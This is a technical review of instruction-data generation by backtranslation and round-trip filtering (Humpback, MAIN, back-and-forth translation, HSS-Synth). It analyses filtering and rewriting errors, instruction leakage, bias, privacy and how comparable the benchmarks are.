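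ChatGPT sometimes refused because the text didn't contain an answer. Chen, Guan and colleagues kept these refusals in the training data so that their rewriter would also learn to refuse, then deleted every finished response that contained "sorry" or "I apologize". This must also delete some good responses, such as letters of apology, but it makes the rewriter a second filter that tests whether the page contains an answer to the question. They needed this filter because Humpback's rating method had failed on the same texts, giving a score of 5 to nearly all 32,000 by its second round.

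With 8,000 selected texts, the win rate was 63.78% with rewriting and 49.19% without it, a gap of about six standard errors. Seed data alone gave 61.70%, so rewriting mostly stopped the web text from making the model worse. With 32,000 rewritten pairs, the win rate was 65.41%, a more convincing improvement over seed data alone, but still less than two standard errors.

The quality of the rewriter matters. When a model trained only on the seed data rewrote the web responses, the win rate was 56.63%, compared with 59.76% when the same model answered the instructions without any web text, so a poor rewriter was apparently worse than none. Chen, Guan and colleagues suspect that the short instructions in the seed data had not prepared the model for prompts that contain a whole web page. Nguyen and colleagues likewise got lower win rates with a seed-trained rewriter, and with Llama-2-7B-chat, than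 with the larger Llama-2-70B-chat.

A larger seed set may help. In *Kun*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2024) used 26,000 hand-annotated Chinese pairs, eight times as many as Humpback used, to train a six-billion-parameter model that refines web text. They score only the instruction before refining the response, because scoring the pair as a whole can discard a good passage that has a bad instruction. Annotators rated 66% of 3,000 refined responses as excellent and 10% as failures. The failure rate ranged from 3% to 17% depending on the source corpus, so refinement did not eliminate the differences between corpora.

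### New errors and outdated scores

Unlike Humpback, back-and-forth translation depends on a stronger model, because a finished assistant writes its responses. REInstruct and Dog Instruct depend on ChatGPT or GPT-4 for a few thousand examples. For a developer who can use such models, the expense is small. Jiang and colleagues paid $38.57 to have GPT-4o-mini create 100,000 pairs. Some developers now replace both the instruction and the response. The *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes how an open model, gpt-oss-120b, rewrote the questions in an older synthetic dataset and generated new answers to them.

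Errors introduced by rewriting are a bigger concern, because the model learns to produce the rewritten text. In one score-5 pair from back-and-forth translation, the web text is a single sentence in which Apple announces that it has completed its purchase of the music app Shazam. The instruction asks for a press release, and the rewritten response has a headline and eight paragraphs, with quotations from both companies' chief executives that are not in the web text. In the San Jose example, the rewritten response partly blames low ridership on a network that mainly serves the city centre, although the web text describes extensions to Mountain View and to the south and east of the city.

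Smaller errors are easy to miss. REInstruct's rewriter correctly removed the glass repair company from the windowpane text. But the cerium oxide polishes out the scratches in the original, while in the rewritten steps its purpose is to "remove any remaining particles". The rewrite reads better than the original page, but its explanation of the most important step is wrong.

*RePro* (Yu and Xiong, 2025) trained a rewriter of pretraining text to stay close to its source, using one reward for quality and three for keeping the meaning, the structure and roughly the length of the original. The rewriter kept about 95% of the source's key points and omitted up to 92% fewer of them than methods that only prompt a model. Without the three faithfulness rewards, the average benchmark score of a small model trained on the rewritten text fell from 0.217 to 0.195, close to the 0.190 it reached on unrewritten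 text alone.

Their measure doesn't transfer directly to instruction data, where a rewrite should leave some things out, such as the congratulations to Haitink. Additions do more harm than omissions, and counting how many of the source's points survive would not detect Apple's extra quotations.

Rewriting also means that the score used to select a pair was not computed on the final pair. If a developer applied MAIN's mutual filter and then rewrote each response y as y′, the filter's cross-entropy would describe y, but the new model would train on y′. A low value would still be some evidence that the page suited the instruction, and so that the rewriter probably had useful material, but it would not be evidence that y′ is accurate or even relevant. The ratings in back-and-forth translation and the check in HSS-Synth have the same limitation, because both come before the final answer. Nguyen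 and colleagues leave filtering the rewritten pairs to future work.

Under the assumptions used earlier for MAIN, scoring 16,800 new pairs would take about 15 minutes on one A100. But a low cross-entropy would mean even less than before, because an assistant's stock phrases are easy to predict whether or not the content is true. The Shazam press release, for example, would probably score well because it uses stock phrases about executives being delighted and excited.

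Comparing y′ with y is more promising, and Dog Instruct's overlap check is a simple version of this. It can catch a response that differs greatly from the page, but not one that changes 1990 to 1971. Patel and colleagues require the rewritten response to be mostly copied text, and they give the finished pair to their judging model. Shen and colleagues polish each passage before generating an instruction for it, so any later score applies to the text used to train the new model. However, the rewriter has to work without the instruction that the passage will answer.

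## Errors that agreement between the models does not catch

A forward model may recover a response because the instruction contains it, or because the text is so common that the instruction hardly matters. Such pairs score well but make poor training examples. Other faults, such as a false claim or a stranger's phone number, may hardly affect the score.

### Instructions that contain the response

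Suppose the source text is a 100-token paragraph about a village flower show. The reverse model's instruction asks for a paragraph about the show and then quotes the original in full, so the forward model only has to copy it. This invented example is pair D in the table, alongside the three used earlier. The information gain is the difference between the two cross-entropies, in nats per token.

| Pair | With instruction | Without instruction | Information gain | IFD, perplexities |
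|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, recipe | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.30 |
| B, article | 0.9 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.41 |
| C, cookie notice | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| D, copied paragraph | 0.05 | 2.0 | 1.95 | 0.14 |

Pair D has by far the lowest mean cross-entropy and also the lowest sum, at 5 nats against 20 for the cookie notice. The cookie notice could be detected by its information gain, but pair D looks even better on that measure, because no other instruction reveals as much about its response. The instruction already contains the paragraph it asks for, so nobody would need to ask, and a model trained on the pair learns only to repeat its prompt.

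Yang and colleagues' method has no step that checks whether an instruction copies from its response. Even a little copying could matter because the mutual filter keeps only 16,800 of the 502,000 candidate pairs. If 1% of the candidates had instructions that quoted most of the response, about 5,000 pairs would rank near the top, and they could take up 30% of the places.

The clearest evidence that a round trip can encourage leakage comes from images. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) studied a system that learns to convert between aerial photographs and maps without matched examples, using about 1,000 of each. One network turns a photograph into a map, and another turns the map back into a photograph. Training pushes each output to look like a real image of its kind, and the final photograph to match the original.

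The recovered photographs contained details that were not visible in the maps. In one, a pattern of black dots on a white roof came back exactly, although the map showed that area as solid grey. When Chu and colleagues increased the local contrast of the maps, a faint texture appeared in areas that had looked blank. The first network had encoded details of the photograph in this texture, and the second had learned to use them. Random noise of only three brightness levels out of 256 changed the recovered photograph almost as much as stronger noise did, and ordinary JPEG compression destroyed the recovery. Smooth noise, which leaves the fine texture intact, had little effect. The second network therefore relied mostly on the hidden signal rather than the visible map.

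Many photographs fit one map, so an ordinary map can't carry enough information to recover a particular photograph. CycleGAN's training passes the recovery error back to the network that draws the map, which teaches it to hide details there. A short instruction also carries too little information to recover a long article, but MAIN and Cycle-Instruct don't pass the recovery error back to their reverse models, so hidden codes seem unlikely and plain quotation is the more realistic risk. The pressure to put details of the article into the instruction would be stronger with a reward like BatCoder's, or if a developer sampled many instructions for each article and kept the one with the lowest cross-entropy.

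HSS-Synth deliberately generates instructions that reveal a lot about the source document. Its prompt requires them to keep the document's key figures, events and defining terms "with exactness", and doesn't limit how much of its wording they can copy.

Peng and colleagues measured how much wording the answers shared with the source documents in 10,000 examples. Overlap in four-word sequences was 25.1 for answers regenerated from the instruction and 27.4 for the final answers, which the model wrote with the document in its prompt. The small gap suggests that the instructions passed on much of the wording, although stock phrases could account for some of the overlap. The longest shared passage was about twice as long in the final answers, so the document still supplied some wording that the instruction did not.

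Limiting the longest run of words that an instruction can share with its response would catch pair D. Dog Instruct's overlap check would not, because it sets a minimum overlap instead of a maximum. This limit would also reject some good pairs, such as a request to correct the spelling in a paragraph, so a developer might exempt editing tasks. Requiring an IFD of at least 0.2, as the BetterMixture entry does, would reject pair D too.

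To detect leakage less obvious than quotation, a developer could paraphrase the instruction and score the pair again, following the idea behind the JPEG test. A large rise in cross-entropy would suggest that the recovery depended on the exact wording. These remedies follow from the mechanism, but no experiment described so far tests them on leaky instructions.

### Text that is predictable whatever the instruction

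The cookie notice scores well because such notices are so alike, and memorised passages score well for a related reason. If a web page reproduces the Gettysburg Address, the reverse model might write an instruction asking for an original speech in honour of fallen soldiers. Under forced scoring, the forward model may give the opening words a low probability, but after "Four score and seven" it can predict nearly all the rest from memory, so the pair gets an excellent score even though the response isn't original.

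If the forward model instead wrote the whole response from the instruction, it would probably produce a different speech, and comparing the two would reveal the mismatch. An upper limit on IFD should also catch the pair, since the speech is almost as predictable without the instruction as with it. Neither test would remove a pair whose instruction asks for the Gettysburg Address by name. That pair is correct, but a model gains little from training on a text it has already memorized.

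A filter that favours low cross-entropy may also favour web pages written by language models, because their text may be easier to predict. Peng and colleagues trained one model on original human documents and another on regenerated answers, then plotted the probability each model gave to the tokens of held-out text of the same kind as its training data. The model trained on regenerated answers predicted most tokens confidently, while the one trained on human documents often failed to. The plots are illustrations, not averages over a dataset, so the pattern may not be general. If it is, it probably matters little for the 2023 web collection that MAIN uses, but it could matter a great deal for a recent crawl. The developer would then be selecting synthetic responses from unknown models while trying to collect human ones.

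A round trip can also miss clutter around a good passage, because a forward model can recover the main content without the clutter. On HSS-Synth's documents, GPT-4.1's agreement check passed 93.8% of instructions before cleaning and 95.9% after it, so any remaining clutter seldom caused a failure. These documents had already passed strict quality filters, so a raw crawl might give a different result.

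Developers can remove much of the clutter in web text before generating any instructions. Li and colleagues' duplication rule for Humpback compares sentences within one segment, so it can miss a notice that appears on many sites. Peng and colleagues also compare whole documents using MinHash, which quickly estimates how many short word sequences two texts share. Their cleaning prompt lists common clutter, including menus, copyright notices, subscription prompts and requests for donations, and defines a passage as useless if removing it would leave the article's argument and main information intact. This is a better test for clutter than predictability, since a necessary sentence can also be easy to predict.

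### Mistakes that both models make

Agreement between two models is more informative when their errors are independent. Suppose 100 of 1,000 pairs contain a false statement. A checker whose errors are independent of the first model's might miss 20 of them. A checker that shares most of the first model's misconceptions might miss 90, even though the two models would agree more often.

*Incorporating Structural Alignment Biases into an Attentional Neural Translation Model* (2016) applies this reasoning to translation. It trains models in both directions to agree on which words correspond, on the grounds that they "make somewhat independent errors". MAIN weakens this independence because its two models start from the same base model and train on the same 3,200 seed pairs. Cycle-Instruct also uses one base model for both directions, and *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation*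 reports that Humpback's instruction writer and rating model share a base model too.

Popular myths are likely to pass the filter. Suppose a page states that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, and the reverse model generates the question "Which man-made structure is visible from the Moon?" The claim probably appears many times in the base model's pretraining data, so the forward model recovers the answer easily. A page that corrects the myth could be harder to predict and rank lower.

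The models can also make the same mistake. Humpback's passage on diamond cuts doesn't connect the emerald cut with Art Deco, but the generated instruction asks for the most popular cuts of the Art Deco era. A forward model that makes the same connection might list the emerald cut, which would make the instruction seem to fit the passage.

Alberti and colleagues checked examples by hand and found that most of those that passed the round trip were still wrong. In their simpler set-up, all three models started from BERT, an earlier language model, and trained on the same labelled data. The check did not measure how many of the errors came from these shared origins. Measuring that would require repeating the check with an answering model of different origin.

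Models trained on MAIN's data did reassuringly well on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite common misconceptions, scoring between 1.6 and 3.8 points above the best of the earlier methods. This compares whole methods, so the filter itself could still have made the data slightly worse in this respect.

A rating filter doesn't necessarily check facts either. None of the five levels in Humpback's rating prompt mentions factual accuracy, although the highest calls for expert knowledge. Li and colleagues even present a wrong answer as an improvement in mathematical reasoning. The question asks for the average speed of a man who jogs twice around a three-mile course, first in 20 minutes and then in 25. The model trained only on seed data counts one lap and answers 4 miles per hour. The model that also trained on web pairs correctly counts six miles in 45 minutes, but answers 13.33 miles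 per hour instead of 8.

HSS-Synth rates documents for accuracy, but with the same model it uses for every later step. On more than 400 texts, its quality ratings matched the majority human label in 86% of cases and agreed with GPT-4.1 in 91%. The higher agreement with GPT-4.1 is consistent with models sharing some judgements that people don't, but the difference is too small to establish that they do.

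Using a forward model from another developer would probably reduce shared errors. Both models would still share myths that are common across the web, because they would have learned from much the same text. Checking whether a claim is true requires evidence from outside the models, such as a reliable reference work or, for code, the result of running it. VeriSelector's simulation step is an example, but few web passages contain anything so easy to run.

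### Open-ended writing and the loss of variety

A request for a short story has many good responses. If a story could continue equally well in ten ways at every token, even a perfect forward model would have a cross-entropy of 2.3 nats per token, compared with 0.9 for the article in pair B. A filter that ranks both in one list will discard the story however well it fits its instruction. Comparing a regenerated story with the original wouldn't solve the problem, since two good stories may have almost nothing in common.

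The mutual filter could therefore leave mainly factual and formulaic text, although its larger gain in science and technology is too uncertain to support this. The rule that prefers high IFD tends to select requests for stories instead. A model trained on data from the mutual filter might answer factual questions well but write dull fiction, and a benchmark with few creative prompts wouldn't reveal the weakness.

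Whether this happens depends on how filtering changes the data, which the available measurements don't isolate. Li and colleagues compare the main verbs and objects of Humpback's seed instructions with those of the pairs that scored at least 4.5. Essays, scripts, code and stories are common in the seed data, while articles, recipes, descriptions and press releases are common in the selected web data. The filter may have removed stories, or the web segments may have contained few to begin with. We can't tell which from the plot because it leaves out the unfiltered pairs. It also covers only 8% of the seed instructions and 13% of the selected ones, because the analysis couldn't identify a verb and object in the rest.

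Peng and colleagues use a more direct measure, the Vendi score. They embed the texts, compute the similarity of every pair and divide the resulting table by the number of texts. If λ₁, λ₂ and so on are the eigenvalues of that table, then

Vendi score = exp(−Σ λᵢ log λᵢ)

The score is effectively a count of different texts, ranging from 1 if all the texts are identical to the total number of texts if none resembles another. HSS-Synth scored higher than LongForm's method or plain rephrasing, both applied to the same documents. This suggests that a pipeline with an agreement check can still produce varied data. But HSS-Synth also gives each instruction a persona and rewrites the answers, which could raise the score even if the check lowers it. History makes up 23.7% of the final dataset and geography 0.5%, but the paper doesn't report the shares before the check.

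The missing comparison would take little effort. A developer could compute the Vendi score for 10,000 random candidate pairs and for 10,000 that passed the filter, and count the types of request in each sample.

If the filter narrows the data, ranking pairs within groups would help. Shen and colleagues cluster texts before pruning partly for this reason. Suppose 50,000 of MAIN's candidate pairs were stories. A single ranking might keep almost none of them, while keeping the same percentage of every group would retain about 1,700. These would still be the most predictable stories, so judging whether the original is *a* good response would suit stories better than testing whether a model can reproduce it.

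Narrow data can come from the seed set or the source text as well as from filtering, and a filter can't add examples that the pool doesn't contain. Shen and colleagues argue that a small seed set passes its topics and style on to the generated instructions. Humpback did badly on requests for unusual formats, such as pictures made of keyboard characters, and Li and colleagues suggest using more web text or giving rare types of text more weight.

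### Bias, unsafe content and private details

A reverse model can write an instruction that a prejudiced article answers clearly. If the prejudice is a familiar stereotype, it may make the article easier to predict. Round-trip consistency therefore gives no reason to reject such a pair. Humpback's rating scale lists "controversial" among the faults that get a score of 1, but this is one word in a long description, and the seed-trained raters missed many faults that were more obvious.

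Li and colleagues tested Humpback for bias on CrowS-Pairs, a set of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped than the other. Its makers designed it to measure how often a model assigns the more stereotyped sentence a higher probability, with 50% as the ideal. Li and colleagues instead report accuracy at detecting biased statements, so higher scores are better in their table.

| Category | LLaMA (%) | Humpback (%) |
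|---|---|---|
| Race or colour | 48.6 | 60.3 |
| Socioeconomic status | 54.7 | 60.5 |
| Gender | 50.0 | 45.4 |
| Disability | 45.0 | 80.0 |
| Nationality | 50.9 | 66.7 |
| Sexual orientation | 52.4 | 58.3 |
| Physical appearance | 44.4 | 58.7 |
| Religion | 50.5 | 73.3 |
| Age | 51.7 | 66.7 |
| Average | 50.0 | 60.3 |

Accuracy rose in eight categories and fell in one, gender, by about 12 of 262 sentence pairs. Li and colleagues rightly warn that detecting bias better doesn't make a model less likely to produce biased answers. They also compared their model with an untuned base model, so the gains may come from instruction tuning in general. A comparison with a model trained only on the seed data would better show what the web text contributed.

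"Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation" tested Humpback's safety on 30 potentially sensitive prompts. Humpback usually answered cautiously or refused. When asked what to slip into a neighbour's dog's food to keep it quiet at night, it declined and suggested earplugs. When asked in which states Joe Biden had cheated to win the 2020 election, it replied that there was no evidence that he had. The paper doesn't say how many replies were unsafe. Even if none were, 30 prompts are so few that the true rate on similar prompts could be as high as about 10%. The test also doesn't compare models trained with and without the filter.

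The model's replies tended to be safer when the prompt included the sentence that marked seed data in training. This suggests that the model learned more caution from the seed conversations than from the web pages. Using that sentence at test time is an easy precaution, but it leaves the unsafe material in the training data. Removing that material would take a separate safety classifier, applied to both the instruction and the response.

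Private details can pass the round-trip filter because they take up little of a page. A random ten-digit phone number adds about 23 nats to the forward model's total loss, or 2.3 for each digit. In a 400-token response, that raises the mean loss per token by less than 0.06 nats, which would seldom change whether the filter keeps the pair. If the model can predict the number, it has probably memorised it, and the pair then gets a better score. Training on such a pair could teach the model to give out the number on request.

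Shen and colleagues warn of a different privacy risk, which comes from the reverse model. Cycle-Instruct trains this model to recover instructions from responses, so someone who had only a chatbot's reply might use it to reconstruct the user's question. A reply about a drug's side effects, for example, could reveal a question about the user's own illness. The paper doesn't test how well such an attack would work. It recommends trying to extract private prompts before release, or using differential privacy, which limits how much any one training example can influence the model, usually by adding noise during training. The risk is greatest for private chat logs, where a method that needs no matched pairs might be especially useful to companies.

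Neither precaution removes a phone number from a web page. To catch personal details like this, a developer has to search the passages before giving them to the reverse model, and also search the generated instructions, since an instruction that copies details from its passage could repeat the number. Peng and colleagues state that their data contains no personally identifiable information, but the pipeline they describe has no step to check for it.

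## Results after fine-tuning and how far they can be compared

Once the pairs are final, the developer adds the seed data and fine-tunes a base model on the mixture. Seed pairs make up about 7% of Humpback's final training set and 16% of MAIN's.

### Mixing the kept pairs with seed data

Seed responses already sound like an assistant, while web responses cover more subjects in many different styles. Li and colleagues add a sentence to each pair to mark its source, much as some translation researchers tag back-translated text. Users of the finished model can include the sentence for seed data, the one for web data, or both in the prompt.

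| Tags in training | Sentences in the prompt at test time | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Both | 66.47 ± 3.04 |
| Yes | Seed sentence only | 62.69 ± 3.06 |
| Yes | None | 62.70 ± 3.07 |
| No | None | 59.96 ± 3.09 |

More than half of the 6.5-point gain comes from using both sentences at test time, a combination the model never saw in training. The whole gain is only about 1.5 standard errors. The errors are large because the test was small. Their size implies about 240 prompts, so Li and colleagues probably used their development set of 256 prompts rather than the 805 in AlpacaEval.

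Training on seed data and web pairs together also beat training on either alone. To find out where the web pairs helped, Li and colleagues compared a model trained only on seed data with one trained on the mixture, using 251 prompts. On 41 of them (16%), the mixture-trained model beat the reference model and the seed-only model did not. Fifteen of these prompts asked for information, 15 for advice, 6 for a piece of writing, 3 for reasoning and 2 for recipes. Li and colleagues don't report how many prompts the seed-only model won and the mixture-trained model lost, so 16% is not the net gain.

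### Humpback's results in 2023

Li and colleagues compared Humpback with other models on AlpacaEval. The largest models of the LLaMA family that had not learned from a stronger model's output scored as follows against text-davinci-003:

| Model | Human-annotated examples | All examples | Win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMA 65B | 1,000 | 1,000 | 62.70 |
| Guanaco 65B | 9,000 | 9,000 | 71.80 |
| Humpback 65B | 3,000 | 45,000 | 83.71 |
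| Humpback 70B (Llama 2) | 3,000 | 45,000 | 87.94 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 1.4 million | 5.7 million | 92.66 |

Guanaco is the most useful comparison for Humpback because both were trained on human examples from Open Assistant. Guanaco used three times as many of these examples but scored 12 points lower, a far larger gap than chance would produce. The web pairs probably explain much of the gap, though the two models also differed in how they were trained. Llama 2 Chat did better than Humpback, but Meta used several hundred times as many human-annotated examples to train it.

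To measure how quickly a dataset's value grows with its size, Li and colleagues trained seven-billion-parameter models on between 100 and 51,200 examples and fitted the equation

w = α log N + C

where w is the win rate, N is the number of examples and C is a constant. The coefficient α was 6.95 for Humpback's data, 5.69 for WizardLM's, 4.43 for Open Assistant's and 1.99 for Alpaca's. Li and colleagues don't specify the base of the logarithm. If it is natural, each doubling of Humpback's data adds about 4.8 points, against 3.1 for Open Assistant.

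The coefficient α describes growth, not quality, so a dataset could have a high α just because small samples of it are poor. Some coefficients are also estimated from very few dataset sizes. LIMA's 2.86 can come from only two or three, since LIMA has only 1,000 examples. The equation also can't hold indefinitely, because a win rate can't exceed 100%.

The gains on knowledge tests call for similar caution. Humpback 65B scored 59.0% on MMLU without worked examples in the prompt, compared with 54.8% for the base model, but the base model scored 63.4% with five worked examples. Fine-tuning mostly made knowledge already in the base model easier to retrieve without examples.

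### MAIN on three base models

Yang and colleagues presented MAIN at EMNLP, a language processing conference, in November 2025. They fine-tuned three base models and compared the results with those from their own versions of LongForm, Humpback, Dog Instruct and back-and-forth translation. All the methods used 20,000 pairs and text from Falcon RefinedWeb, a large English web collection. The table gives MAIN's scores, with its lead over the best of the other four methods in brackets.

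| Benchmark | Llama-2-7B | Mistral-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval win rate | 58.20 (+5.85) | 48.94 (+3.15) | 61.30 (+7.37) |
| IFEval prompts, strict | 20.22 (+3.40) | 23.47 (+5.12) | 74.90 (+2.07) |
| IFEval conditions, loose | 35.37 (+3.36) | 38.84 (+4.74) | 87.61 (+2.89) |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 57.08 (+1.02) | 55.12 (+0.92) | 66.93 (+1.57) |
| MMLU | 45.47 (−0.37) | 52.93 (+2.65) | 80.26 (+1.93) |
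| HellaSwag (everyday events) | 81.22 (+0.89) | 79.38 (+0.26) | 84.07 (−0.18) |
| Winogrande (pronoun puzzles) | 74.51 (+0.38) | 72.38 (−0.86) | 80.72 (+1.09) |
| TruthfulQA | 47.40 (+1.63) | 49.76 (+3.78) | 59.49 (+3.15) |

MAIN leads in 21 of the 24 comparisons. On AlpacaEval, its lead is between two and three standard errors on Llama-2-7B, about three on Qwen2.5-14B and little more than one on Mistral-7B. Its leads on the strict IFEval score range from about one to two standard errors. None of these results is decisive alone, but leads this consistent across three models would seldom occur by chance. The ablation on Llama-2-7B suggests that most of MAIN's advantage on that model comes from how it generates instructions rather than from its filter.

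The comparison lacks a model trained on the 3,200 seed pairs alone. In *REInstruct*, about 3,000 Open Assistant pairs gave the older Llama-7B a win rate of 61.70%, which is higher than MAIN's 58.20% with Llama-2-7B and 16,800 additional pairs. Differences between the two papers' procedures may well explain this result. But without a seed-only model trained in the same way as the others, Yang and colleagues can show that MAIN's web pairs are better than those from other methods, but not that adding them improves on training with the seed data alone.

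The paper's text gives Qwen2.5-14B's AlpacaEval win rate as 71.30, but the table gives 61.30. If the table is right, Qwen2.5-14B leads Llama-2-7B by only three points on AlpacaEval but by 55 points on the strict IFEval score.

The September 2025 version of the paper also labels the same IFEval scores in two different ways. For Llama-2-7B, MAIN's scores are 20.22, 23.36, 31.17 and 35.37. The main results label 23.36 as the loose prompt score and 31.17 as the strict condition score, and the filter ablation swaps those labels. The labels in the main results are more likely to be correct. Loose scoring ignores only superficial faults, so it should add just a few points, but under the ablation's labels it would add 11 to 12.

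For Qwen2.5-14B, though, the four scores in the same columns are 74.90, 84.03, 79.93 and 87.61, and the ablation's labels fit better. With those labels, loose scoring adds 5.0 and 3.6 points, compared with 9.1 and 7.7 with the main table's labels. The scores may therefore be in a different order in different models' rows, so the table above leaves out the two middle columns.

In an additional test, Llama-2-13B fine-tuned on MAIN's data had a strict prompt score of 18.98 on IFEval, and all four of its IFEval scores were slightly below those of the smaller Llama-2-7B. The differences are within the noise, but one would expect the larger model to score higher. MAIN beat back-and-forth translation by 2.9 points on Llama-2-13B and by 3.7 points on Qwen2.5-3B.

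For a multilingual test, Yang and colleagues used 3,200 Open Assistant pairs, 640 each in French, Japanese, Spanish, Arabic and Chinese. They drew 500,000 responses from mC4, a multilingual web collection, and again selected a final 20,000 pairs. The base model was Qwen2.5-14B. JMMLU, AMMLU and CMMLU are Japanese, Arabic and Chinese counterparts of MMLU.

| Test | Humpback | Back-and-forth translation | MAIN |
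|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, French | 63.3 | 65.3 | 69.7 |
| IFEval, Japanese | 46.0 | 50.1 | 51.8 |
| IFEval, Spanish | 42.0 | 43.2 | 47.1 |
| JMMLU | 60.5 | 62.7 | 64.9 |
| AMMLU | 57.3 | 59.8 | 59.6 |
| CMMLU | 81.9 | 80.6 | 83.5 |

MAIN scores highest on five of the six tests and is practically level in Arabic. This is useful evidence that the method isn't limited to English, but all the languages tested have plenty of web text. The tests don't cover languages like Odia, where a reverse model would have much more trouble.

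### Why Humpback scores 71% in one paper and 41% in another

*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* also includes a Llama-2-7B model trained on Humpback's data. Its win rate was 70.77%, compared with 41.02% for the equivalent model in MAIN's comparison. Both papers use the same base model, 805 prompts and reference model, with GPT-4 as the judge. The gap of nearly 30 points is about five times MAIN's lead over its closest competitor.

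| | Nguyen and colleagues | Yang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 70.77% | 41.02% |
| Source of text | ClueWeb | Falcon RefinedWeb |
| Instructions | Humpback's original ones | From a new reverse model |
| Data | 12,800 web pairs and 3,200 seed pairs | 20,000 pairs |
| Training | Best of 600, 900 and 1,200 steps | Two epochs |
| Prompt at test time | Better of two tagged prompts | No tags mentioned |

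The amount of data can't be the reason, because Yang and colleagues used more data, and in Nguyen and colleagues' tests, increasing the ClueWeb pairs from 3,200 to 12,800 raised the win rate by less than three points.

The choice of corpus probably explains little either, since Nguyen and colleagues found nearly the same win rates with ClueWeb, Dolma and C4. But they didn't test RefinedWeb, and all their pairs had passed a rating filter. For Dolma, the reverse model and the rating model each had 70 billion parameters.

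The quality of the instructions and ratings seems more important. Yang and colleagues had to rebuild Humpback on new text, and their experiments with Llama-2-7B start from a base model a tenth of that size. A weaker reverse model writes worse instructions, and a weaker rater accepts more of the bad ones. *DoG-Instruct* offers some support, reporting a win rate of 41.0% for an unofficial copy of Humpback's data, almost exactly what Yang and colleagues found. Outside attempts to recreate the data may have produced worse data than the original.

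Other choices will have raised the higher figure. In Humpback's own test, tags and the right prompt raised the result by up to 6.5 points. Nguyen and colleagues also reported the best of three training lengths and the better of two prompts. Each result has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so picking the highest of several could add another point or two by chance. They selected results this way for every dataset they tested at this scale, so the selection affects comparisons with other papers more than comparisons within their own.

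These factors together might account for eight or nine points. The rest could come from the data, the judge or details of training. For example, GPT-4 went through several versions in these years, and they may have judged the same answers differently. Training Llama-2-7B on the original Humpback pairs with Yang and colleagues' settings would isolate the effect of the data.

Back-and-forth translation shows a similar gap, with 74.38% in its own paper and 50.37% in MAIN's. Yang and colleagues describe the method as backtranslation followed by filtering and don't mention the rewriting step. If they left that step out, they tested a weaker version of the method, because Nguyen and colleagues, who proposed it, got their best results with rewritten responses.

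Even so, both papers rank back-and-forth translation above Humpback, but their scores for the two methods differ, as does the gap between them. Yang and colleagues found that MAIN outperformed Humpback when they tested both, although the published win rates, 70.77% for Humpback and 58.20% for MAIN, would suggest that Humpback is far better.

Win rates on the same benchmark aren't necessarily comparable either. Shen and colleagues also report win rates on AlpacaEval, but their reference is a model trained on all the complete pairs. A score of 50% there means matching ordinary supervised training rather than text-davinci-003.

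### A judge that prefers long answers

Models used as judges tend to prefer longer answers, and web passages are long. Nguyen and colleagues measured average response lengths of 442 tokens in Humpback's data and 468 in the filtered and rewritten Dolma data, compared with 273 in Open Assistant and 163 in Alpaca-GPT4. A model trained on longer responses will usually write longer answers, so it may win more comparisons without being more helpful.

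Correcting for answer length can change which model ranks higher, as it did in Nguyen and colleagues' results on AlpacaEval 2. A 70-billion-parameter model trained on filtered and rewritten web pairs had a win rate of 12.07%, compared with 11.62% for a model trained on ShareGPT's conversations. After the correction, the model trained on web pairs scored 16.68% and the ShareGPT model scored 18.42%, although the judge and the answers were the same.

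The correction may itself favour ShareGPT, which consists of conversations with ChatGPT. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, the corrected scores were almost identical, at 19.09% and 19.14%. The web data led by more than three points on the older benchmark, but that lead is hard to trust.

Response length does not fully explain the win rates, however. Responses in Open Orca, a dataset of GPT-4 answers to academic tasks, average only 181 tokens, but a seven-billion-parameter model trained on them won 74.20% of the time, about as often as with the best web data.

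Yang and colleagues don't report length-corrected win rates or the average length of each model's answers. This matters especially for MAIN because its filter could select unusually short or long responses, depending on how the developer computes the cross-entropy. IFEval is less exposed to this problem because it needs no judging model, so MAIN's leads on IFEval are better evidence than its win rates, even with the confusion over headings.

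Human judges could provide another check. To evaluate Humpback, Li and colleagues chose 29 raters from 1,000 applicants and found their preferences roughly consistent with GPT-4's. The raters preferred Humpback to the first version of Claude, although Claude had a higher AlpacaEval win rate (88.39%). But people can favour long answers too, so agreement between the raters and GPT-4 doesn't rule out a bias towards length.

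### Tests by other groups and on newer models

*Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* shares three authors with the Humpback paper, so its experiments are not fully independent. Shen and colleagues provide a more independent test. On four of their five collections, all six seeded versions of backtranslation beat the untuned Llama-3.1-8B, mostly by one to four points on average. The basic method therefore works for other researchers, at least on fairly clean text.

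Shen and colleagues also write that their Cycle-Instruct loop outperforms training on 80% of the complete pairs in every evaluation. Cycle-Instruct has the higher benchmark average on four collections, though on one of them by only 0.03 points. But on Dolly it scored 51.1, while training on 80% of the pairs scored 52.5. All of these models were trained with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights and trains only those, so full fine-tuning might give different results.

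In 2026, Peng and colleagues compared HSS-Synth with LongForm's simpler backtranslation on Qwen3-8B-Base and two other base models. The scores are unweighted averages over eight capabilities.

| Base model | Untuned | LongForm's method | HSS-Synth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 34.4 | 37.0 | 47.7 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 50.9 | 43.4 | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 47.9 | 37.6 | 57.8 |

LongForm's method helped Llama-3.1-8B slightly but made both Qwen models considerably worse. The Qwen models start from higher scores, so mediocre training data can lower them more. Three models from two families are too few to establish a pattern, but they show that gains on a 2023 base model don't guarantee gains on a newer one.

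HSS-Synth comes close to the official instruction-tuned Qwen3-8B. Peng and colleagues report averages of 57.84 for HSS-Synth and 60.70 for the official model, but the official model's eight scores average 58.84, which would reduce the gap from nearly three points to one. The official model is well ahead in instruction following, at 56.1 against 47.7, and in writing, at 64.5 against 60.0. HSS-Synth is slightly ahead in five of the other six capabilities.

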